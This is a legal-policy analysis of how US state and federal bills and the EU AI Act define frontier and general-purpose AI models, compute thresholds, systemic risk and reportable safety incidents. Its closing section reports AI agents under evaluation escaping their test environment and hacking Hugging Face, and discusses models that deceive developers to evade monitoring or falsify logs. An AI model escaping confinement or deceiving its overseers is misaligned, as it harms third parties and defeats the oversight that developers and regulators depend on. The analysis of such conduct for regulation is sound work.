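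The less directly an indicator measures risk, the easier it is to use. Nobody can reliably measure the risk from a model. Benchmarks measure capability with some success, but only after training, so a capability test cannot easily govern how a company trains a model. Training compute can be estimated in advance, but it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a proxy for a proxy is especially likely to stop serving its purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure works less well once people have a reason to target it. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, a developer that planned a run of 1.02 × 10^26 could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and lose almost nothing in performance.

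### How many models cross the threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to use more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, Epoch's median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gives about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, and its aggressive scenario gives about 80 and 528. Critics of the threshold were still citing the median figures in August 2026.

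The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly because training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to grow 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about a tenth of the largest run 18 months later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

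These figures count models, not regulated companies. Several of the models will come from the same developer, and California's heavier duties also depend on revenue. On the other hand, Epoch AI counts only publicly known, notable models and treats everything built on one main training run as a single model. It therefore counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, as one. A regulator who counted each released version separately would find more models.

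A law could set a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only about 11 notable models would exceed that threshold in 2030, so the class would stay small without frequent amendment. However, a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' runs, which companies often keep secret, and a dangerous model would still drop out of the class as others grew.

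### What counts as training

The Future of Privacy Forum reads SB 53 as adding the compute from all later fine-tuning and modification to that of the original run. This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, but it may also cover people the legislature didn't have in mind. Suppose a two-person company downloads a model trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it for a few hundred dollars. The modified model's total is above the threshold, so on a literal reading the company has trained a frontier model. It would escape the duties that depend on revenue but might have to publish a transparency report before releasing its version. SB 1047's final text avoided this result by setting a separate minimum for fine-tuning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune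 or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's nearly identical definition covers them.

*Distillation* raises the opposite problem. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce training material for a small "student", which can acquire much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Take a student with 30 billion parameters that learns from 5 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher with a trillion parameters. The student's training compute depends on what one includes:

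- The student's own training uses 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 operations.
- Writing the material takes the teacher about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^25 in all, which raises the total to about 1.1 × 10^25.
- Training the teacher took 1.02 × 10^26, which would raise the total to about 1.1 × 10^26.

Only the last total exceeds the threshold, but it is the hardest to reconcile with SB 53's wording, because the student is a new model rather than a modification of the teacher. A distilled model is therefore probably not covered by the law, however capable it is.

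The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, groups distillation with quantization (storing a model's parameters less precisely) and pruning (deleting some of them) as ways to get high capability without a large training run. For legal purposes, quantization and pruning differ from distillation because they start from the parameters of an existing model, so the original training run should still count towards the total.

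*Inference-time compute* is the computation a model uses to answer a question, and it is not training compute. Newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and often do better when they can work longer. A model with a trillion parameters uses about 10^15 operations to write 500 tokens and a thousand times as many to write 500,000. Its owner can therefore improve its results on hard problems by letting it write more, without changing its status under SB 53. Reinforcement learning complicates the distinction because the model writes large numbers of answers during training. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, which probably includes the compute used to write those answers. A developer that has an older model write practice problems for a new one could argue that this compute is part of neither model's training.

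### Scope tests since SB 53

Lawmakers have since tried several combinations of compute, money and official judgment to decide which models count. Besides the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the table includes the AI Kill Switch Act and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act is a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order that a dangerous system be slowed or stopped.

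| Text | Which models or systems | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties |
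| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Two tiers for heavier duties, based on revenue and AI spending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in training cost | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Executive Order 14409 | Those an official designates for their cyber capabilities | Any developer that volunteers |

SB 53 got its present scope from late amendments. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered. Revenue is easy to verify because large companies report it, but it is another proxy, and a revenue threshold misses a well-funded laboratory that has no products on sale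 yet.

New York first adopted a more elaborate definition, then dropped it. The RAISE Act as signed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it also covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act with a memorandum complaining of "broad compliance obligations" imposed "without adequate specificity". Her complaint applies more to the act's duties than to its scope, which was defined largely by numerical thresholds. The March 2026 amendments replaced both the duties and the scope with California's wording.

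The amendments widened the law's scope in one way and narrowed it in another. With the cost floor gone, the law will keep covering models above 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper. But removing the distillation clause took away the most direct way to cover small models that learn their abilities from larger ones, though the clause covered less than it appeared to. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the student in the earlier example costs about $900,000 to train, well under the $5 million minimum, so it would have qualified only if the cost of having the teacher write the training material also counted.

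New York's law now covers only foundation models, where it used to cover any AI model of sufficient size and cost. A system trained solely on biological sequences will probably fall outside both New York's and California's laws, however much computation went into it. Executive Order 14110 treated such systems more strictly than general ones. Unlike California, New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research.

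The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act largely followed the state definitions but added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July US House bill sets no financial threshold for frontier developers. Classification above that level depends on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The "very large" tier, the one subject to assessment by licensed outside verifiers, requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

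The July bill also contains a drafting error. A model's compute total includes any "substantial modification" of an earlier model, but the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a *frontier* model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters. This makes the definition of a frontier model circular, and it adds to the compute total a step that involves no training. The practical effect is small because the bill lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately.

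The Kill Switch bill has a larger gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach involving a model it had not released. The revenue test would also exempt a new system during its first months on the market, because the system would have no earnings from the previous year, unless regulators treated it as a version of an older one. A system must meet both the revenue test and the training-cost test, so one that cost $1 billion to train would be exempt if it had earned only $400 million.

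*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) has no public threshold. It directs several departments to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and if it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order never defines "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the meaning to the classified process.

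The test measures capability directly, officials can revise it without a new law, and a distilled model counts if it performs well enough. But because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check whether similar models receive similar treatment. A model that excelled only at biology would also not qualify. The secrecy would be hard to defend in a law with penalties, but it burdens developers less here because participation is voluntary and the order expressly rules out a mandatory license.

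### The argument over compute thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation argues that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. It expects the threshold, which was meant for a handful of systems, to soon impose paperwork on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, while exempting efficient or distilled models that are equally capable. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

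Defenders of compute thresholds can answer the first half of this objection fairly well. A threshold doesn't have to identify dangerous models if it only decides whose models deserve a closer look. Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue has to assess and document the risks of even a harmless model above the threshold, but it can afford to do so. Smaller developers have lighter duties. A numerical threshold also has the advantage that Kaplow attributes to rules, since most software companies can see at once that they are far below it.

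It is hard to tell whether models below the threshold are dangerous, because nobody is required to examine them. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Extending the definition to models that meet a capability test, even if they fall below the threshold, would cover these models, but developers would then have to test many more systems to find out whether the law applied to them.

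The best reply is that new abilities have tended to appear first in the models with the most training compute and to reach smaller ones later. If that continues, a compute threshold covers the first model that can do something dangerous, when governments and other companies are least prepared for it. How much this helps depends on how long smaller models take to catch up. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that first requires 10^27 operations becomes available below 10^26 after about two years. Distillation could reduce that to months. A legislature would then need to let someone lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced lets the Commerce Department only raise it.

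## What "general-purpose" and "systemic risk" mean in EU law

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than American law does. California's and New York's laws start at 10^26 operations, while the European Commission's guidance starts at 10^23. The act's basic category, the "general-purpose AI model" (GPAI model), has no number in its definition. Providers of GPAI models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of GPAI models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

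### The definition phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) of the act defines a GPAI model in a single sentence. The table takes its phrases in order.

| Phrase | What it excludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI model" | Software that isn't a model | The act doesn't define "AI model" |
| "including where" developers train it on much data by self-supervision | Nothing | It only gives an illustration |
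| "displays significant generality" | Narrow models | Vague and close to circular |
| "competently performing" | Models that do everything badly | Vague, with no standard of comparison |
| "a wide range of distinct tasks" | Narrow models | Vague, with no way to count tasks |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Nothing | None, since it only blocks an excuse |
| can become part of "a variety of downstream systems" | Almost nothing | Nearly every useful model can |
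| except for research, development or prototyping before release | Some unreleased models | Mostly repeats a limit found elsewhere |

"Significant generality" is close to circular because it says that a general-purpose model is a general one. The phrase about tasks gives the definition some content, but if generality only means the ability to perform many tasks, the definition states one condition twice. If generality means something more, the additional meaning is undefined. Recital 98, part of the act's explanatory preamble, treats the two phrases as one condition, saying that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, should count as meeting both.

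The word "distinct" would clarify the definition only if there were an agreed way to tell tasks apart. Translating French into German and German into French could count as one task or two, so a model that translates between any two of 50 languages could be performing one task or 2,450.

The Commission has not explained "competently", as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out in a series of notes on legal definitions of AI. The word could mean performing as well as an expert, as well as an average person, or just well enough to be useful. They also question limiting the definition to competent models, since incompetence is often a reason to regulate people. A model that gave poor advice on every area of law might fall outside the definition even if small businesses relied on it. But if the word were deleted, a model that produced nonsense in response to any request could be said to "perform"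 every task.

The exception for research adds little, because the act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the market, and the exception ends at that point. *Recital 97* narrows it to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The exception also makes it unclear when providers must notify the Commission. A provider must do so within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training starts. But read literally, the exception would mean that a model still in development isn't yet a GPAI model, so there would be nothing to notify.

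The Commission avoids this result by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run. It also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could still argue that the exception applies.

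Definitions of "AI model" are often missing. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that discuss definitions of AI models or systems, and kept 37 of the 896 they screened. They also read laws, standards and policy documents by hand, focusing on the EU, the United States and China, and collected more than 80 definitions. Across both searches, they counted 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models, with some definitions counted twice. Many of the 43 describe a model only by its role in a system.

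Sun and colleagues then traced which definitions drew on which. Most of those in laws and standards go back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and especially to its 2019 paper on AI principles. An earlier source is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. These common sources make national laws easier to compare, but they also leave the laws with the same unclear boundary between a model and a system. The tracing is good evidence of borrowing but weaker evidence that the borrowed wording has caused harm, since the legal disputes that the paper discusses also depended on differences in privacy law and other matters.

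Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. Under that definition, a company that removes the filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about weapons has changed the system but not the model, so it has no new duties as the provider of a modified model. The AI Act's text does not settle whether such a filter is part of the model or the system.

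### Where the wording came from

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no category for a model with many purposes. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, added the "general purpose AI system", one that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation and image recognition. The definition applied regardless of how the provider marketed the system, and the Council noted that such a system could be built into other systems. The final act keeps both points in its phrases about marketing and downstream systems.

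Parliament's June 2023 version instead used "foundation model", defined as a model trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The final definition kept the generality and the range of tasks but changed "distinctive", which strictly means characteristic rather than separate, to "distinct". Recitals 98 and 99 still say "distinctive", presumably a leftover from Parliament's draft.

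A more important change is that the test in the final act depends on what the model displays and can do, whereas the Council's depended on what the provider intended and Parliament's on how the provider designed the model. This makes the definition harder to evade, because a provider can deny an intention more easily than a demonstrated ability. However, a provider may not know whether its model qualifies until it has tested the model.

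The institutions also disagreed about how to regulate models given this label. According to Lenhart and colleagues, Parliament wanted public disclosures for every foundation model, the Council preferred a code of conduct because it feared for young European companies, and the Commission wanted heavier duties only for models with "high impact capabilities". The final act adopted the Commission's two levels of duties, so its definition of a GPAI model only has to identify models that should face some documentation duties.

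### The Commission's indicator

Two weeks before the duties took effect in August 2025, the European Commission published its reading of the definition in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines' "indicative criterion", a model is presumptively a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

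The Commission derived the number from Recital 98's billion parameters. It estimated the compute of eight models with very roughly a billion parameters, got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and took 10^23 as typical. Its consultation paper had proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records. The Commission raised the figure because several of its earlier examples were research models from academic groups and nonprofits, which it thought unrepresentative of what the act should cover. It included the type of output because it considers language the ability that lets a model do the widest range of tasks.

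A model that meets the numerical criterion but "exceptionally" lacks significant generality is not a GPAI model, and a model that fails the criterion can exceptionally be one. Most providers can therefore use the number to tell whether their model qualifies, but hard cases still depend on the definition's vague wording. The guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, and until it does, the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

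The guidelines illustrate the criterion with one model that is in scope and nine that are not. One of the nine generates sound effects and can also produce speech, but too incoherently to keep up a brief conversation. The Commission doesn't count the speech, which is the closest it comes to explaining "competently". In another example, the Commission seems to misapply the criterion. It writes that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because the model "can generate images", but the criterion requires generating images from text. This doesn't change the result, since the Commission then excludes the model as too narrow.

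### Two hard cases

The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech. The model meets the indicator for a GPAI model because it produces text and was trained with ten times the required compute. But the Commission says it is not a GPAI model if transcription is the only task it can do competently.

Suppose its developer then teaches it to translate what it hears, to summarize meetings and finally to answer any question about a recording. By the end it is probably general. The guidelines don't specify which addition made it general, and the compute threshold doesn't settle the question, because the model was above it from the start. If the developer never added anything, neither set of duties would apply to the model, even at 2 × 10^25 operations, because the systemic-risk category includes only GPAI models.

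For a small but capable model, the guidelines supply an example without discussing it. One of the eight models that the Commission used to set the threshold has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22

The total is below 10^23, so this is not a GPAI model under the indicator. Recital 98 suggests that it is one, because it has well over a billion parameters and a great deal of training data (presumably used for self-supervision, the normal method for language models). Another of the eight has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital's presumption, but it meets the indicator because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which brings its total to 1.3 × 10^23.

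If the larger model can write, translate, summarize and program reasonably well, the act's text should prevail and the model is a GPAI model. Another 1.1 trillion training tokens would have put it over the threshold, and its generality is very unlikely to depend on them. Its provider would have little reason to volunteer that it is a GPAI model. The stakes are small, though, because a wrong answer would deprive the public only of some documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data.

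### Modified and distilled models

Many companies adapt models that somebody else trained, but the act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, it does so only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

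If the company continues to train all N parameters, the test reduces to a comparison of data. With D tokens in the original training and D′ in the modification, the condition is

6 × N × D′ > (1/3) × 6 × N × D, or D′ > D/3

so the size of the model cancels out. To become the provider of a new version of a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, a company would need about 5.7 trillion more. The two-person company from the earlier example, which fine-tunes a frontier model for a few hundred dollars, is far below this. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit becomes a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

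The Commission currently expects few modifications to qualify. Its indicator is weak because compute measures the effort behind a change better than the danger. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute, but it could alter the model's systemic risk more than training on a trillion tokens of new text. Such a change arguably meets the Commission's underlying test without reaching its compute indicator.

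Descriptions of the indicator also vary in strength. The guidelines call it indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says a significant change "will generally be presumed" above one third. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed it, which sounds like a fixed rule. A company that read only the FAQ might not realize the Commission could pursue it for a smaller but more dangerous change.

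The guidelines settle some questions that American statutes leave open. When a developer averages the parameters of several models, the compute used to train all of them counts towards the new model's total. In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher does not count, but the compute it uses to generate private training data does. The 30-billion-parameter student from the earlier example, which California's law probably misses, would therefore total about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in the EU, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so if the developer published the teacher's output, the student's total would drop to 9 × 10^23 even though the model would be the same.

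### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Under Article 51, a GPAI model is classified as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

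The comparison with the most advanced models sets a standard that changes as models improve, as does the British government's definition for the Bletchley summit. The Commission accepts this and says it expects the level that counts as high-impact capabilities to change. It doesn't say how many models can be among the most advanced at once. To make the test usable, the act sets a fixed threshold, presuming that a GPAI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

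Article 3(65) defines systemic risk with several qualifiers. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means through the products that other companies build on the model.

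"Specific" is the most troublesome of these words. Suppose a leading model and a simple program from 2015 both rank job applicants with foreign names lower. If "specific" means only the most capable models can create the risk, biased hiring is never a systemic risk, however many people it affects. If it means high capability makes the risk worse, biased hiring could qualify, because employers would trust a leading model with more decisions. Lenhart and colleagues call the phrase vague and report that people argued over this while drafting the EU's code of practice for GPAI models.

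The definition also departs from the established meaning of systemic risk in finance, which is the risk that one failure triggers others until the whole system breaks down. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the AI Act extends the term to harm from models' interaction with society, such as damage to democracy, and that this harm is far harder to measure than a banking crisis. The lawmakers wrote their own definition, so this isn't stretching in Sartori's sense. But readers who know the term from banking may still expect it to mean a cascade of failures, and only the definition's clause about the value chain retains that idea.

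Carey argues that the act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that it leaves companies to decide much of what the term means. Article 51 supports him, because a model qualifies through its capabilities or impact, without anyone having to identify a particular systemic risk. The definition of systemic risk matters mainly afterwards, when the provider decides what to assess. Classifying models this way is defensible in a precautionary law, since nobody can list the dangers of a new model before examining it, but it makes "with systemic risk" a misleading name for a class defined mostly by capability.

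The two routes may also conflict. Annex XIII presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore try to designate a popular model with ordinary abilities. Its provider could reply that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model lacks. The Commission would answer that Article 51 expressly accepts an equivalent "impact" as an alternative. A court would then have to decide which provision controls.

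### How a provider rebuts the presumption

A provider should estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith might use 1.04 × 10^25. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission and can attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks.

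The provider must supply the evidence for an exemption. Its most promising argument is that the model will not match the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark results or, if training isn't finished, by forecasts of them. The Commission also recommends describing the model's architecture, data and expected use of tools. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, because it thinks a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must manage.

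The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 would have used less than an eighth of the estimated compute of Grok-3, a model nearly two years older. Unless its developer has found a much more efficient method, it is unlikely to match the most advanced models, so its provider should have a good case for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. If the Centre for the Governance of AI is right that at least 103 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, most models above the threshold will not be among the most advanced, and their providers will have the same case for a rebuttal that the act treats as exceptional.

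The procedure also handles aging models poorly. If the Commission designated a model under Annex XIII, its provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The guidelines describe no similar request for a model that qualified through its compute. A model that was among the best in 2025 may therefore keep its status after dozens of others have overtaken it, even though its capabilities would no longer meet the definition of high-impact. Keeping the status may be safer, but it doesn't follow from the act's wording.

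### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models stayed on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for supervising certain AI systems built on GPAI models, so whether a model is "general-purpose" can now also determine which authority a company answers to.

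The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without a new law, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that month that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would pass the threshold within months. An internal note from earlier in the year, described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. The number is easier to revise, but raising it would not clarify what "specific to the high-impact capabilities" means.

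The guidelines appear unchanged. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to July 18, 2026, but this is probably an error for July 18, 2025, when the Commission published the original version.

### Definitions without duties

Other governments have taken up the EU's concept more readily than its duties. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of frontier models. They read the primary texts and coded individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded the duties they had confirmed were missing, so that each absence would count as a finding.

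Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and most definitions were in guidance and strategy documents. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

The paper is a working draft, and the 22 percent partly reflects its method. Schwab and colleagues included national strategies and legislative proposals, which are by nature not binding, and counted minor and major provisions equally. The finding about definitions is less affected because it covers only the binding instruments. In some cases the lack of a definition is also reasonable, since a law that bans a harmful use of any AI system does not need to define a general-purpose one.

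A vague definition does little harm if it appears only in a strategy document, because no company's duties depend on it. But if a legislature later copies the definition into a statute, the law will contain wording that regulators have never had to apply and companies have had no reason to contest.

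## Which harms and incidents count

Once a company knows that a law covers its model, it needs to know which harms count. California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" to cover harms that might happen and "critical safety incident" to cover events that already have. New York has since adopted most of California's wording, and the federal proposals borrow heavily from it, so gaps in these two definitions are likely to carry over into other laws.

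### Catastrophic risk, condition by condition

In the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets seven conditions:

1. It is "foreseeable".
2. It is "material".
3. The developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage or use of one, will "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or damages or destroys property at a cost of over $1 billion.
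5. The harm arises from "a single incident".
6. In that incident, the model gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits certain acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Those acts are cyberattacks and anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
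7. No exclusion applies. The exclusions are for publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software to which the model "did not materially contribute".

The figures in the fourth condition are exact, but harm to people and damage to property count separately. An incident that seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. "Property" includes intangible property, so a lawyer could ask whether a cyberattack that wipes $1 billion off a company's share value has caused a loss of property. The US House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, whose definition mostly follows California's, settles that point by excluding "the loss of value of equity".

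The "single incident" condition may exclude more than its drafters expected. Suppose a model running without supervision extorts 1,000 small companies at a cost of $2 million each. The total is $2 billion, but if each extortion is a separate incident, each falls far below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so the answer could depend on whether a court treats the extortions as one incident or 1,000. Software makes attacks easy to repeat, so this is one of the more plausible ways to cause enormous harm.

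The exclusion for harm involving other software seems redundant, because the third condition already requires a material contribution. A court that assumes every clause has a purpose might read the exclusion as requiring the developer to prove that its model did not contribute.

The exclusion for public information is more careful. The information must be available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can't excuse its chatbot because a competitor's gives the same answer. The FRONTIER Act repeats this exclusion but undermines it elsewhere. Where California requires "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, the federal bill requires assistance "that is not publicly available", with no exception for assistance available from other models. If two companies released models that could help somebody build a weapon, each could argue that the assistance was publicly available.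 The federal wording is otherwise broader, since it adds cyber weapons and doesn't require the help to be expert-level.

### Critical safety incidents

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has four alternatives, or limbs, and an event needs to meet only one. The table gives each a short name. A model's weights are its parameters, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Limb | What it covers | Does it require death or injury? |
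|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changing or copying of them | Yes, "death or bodily injury" |
| Realized harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, to more than 50 people, unless property losses exceed $1 billion |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Yes, "death or bodily injury" |
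| Deception | A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

An incident involving model weights or loss of control counts if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. But if a thief copies a model's weights in March and somebody uses the copy to hurt people in December, the developer has nothing to report under the weights provision until December. By then nobody can get the copies back, and the developer may never learn that the injuries involved its model.

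Under SB 53, a developer that discovers that a critical safety incident creates "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, instead of the usual 15 days. But the event must already be a critical safety incident, so a theft or a loss of control triggers the 24-hour deadline only after someone has been harmed. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

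The act defines "critical safety incident" again in its whistleblower protections. In that version, which FindLaw reproduces from California's Labor Code, misuse of weights also counts if it results in "damage to, or loss of, property". The same theft can therefore be a critical safety incident in one part of the law and not in another. The drafters may have changed one definition and forgotten the other.

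The injury conditions exclude minor lapses, such as an engineer opening a file of weights without permission or a test model running for ten minutes after somebody tells it to stop. A state office that received a report of every such lapse might miss the serious incidents. But the conditions also exclude a foreign government's theft of a leading model. They fit poorly with the legislature's findings in SB 53, which describe incident reporting as a way to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

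### The Hugging Face test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody appears to have been physically injured, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion depends on the conditions in each of the four limbs, not on the models being unreleased. None of the limbs requires a release, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use.

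The event does not meet either requirement of the weights limb. The agents broke into another company's systems, and there is no sign that anybody took OpenAI's weights. Even if somebody had taken them, the event would have been reportable under this limb only if an injury had followed.

The event does not meet the realized-harm limb because the damage was too small. To qualify, the attack would have had to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The event easily meets several other conditions for a catastrophic risk, since the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. Whether the risk was "foreseeable" is arguable, though a company that confines its agents has presumably foreseen that they might get out. A regulator would have to strain the text to argue that the limb covers any "harm" from a catastrophic risk, however small,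 because a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above those thresholds, and it has not materialized until harm on that scale occurs.

The incident falls outside the loss-of-control limb because it caused no injury. Agents that escape and attack a stranger are out of control in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that it never lost the ability to switch them off. If the agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had been harmed by delayed treatment, the event would very probably have been reportable.

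The deception limb requires no harm, so it offers the only serious argument that OpenAI had to report. It has three conditions, and all of them are arguable:

- The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer. An agent that finds a gap in its confinement and leaves has deceived nobody, whereas one that falsifies its logs has. The answer depends on how the agents got out and whether they hid what they were doing.
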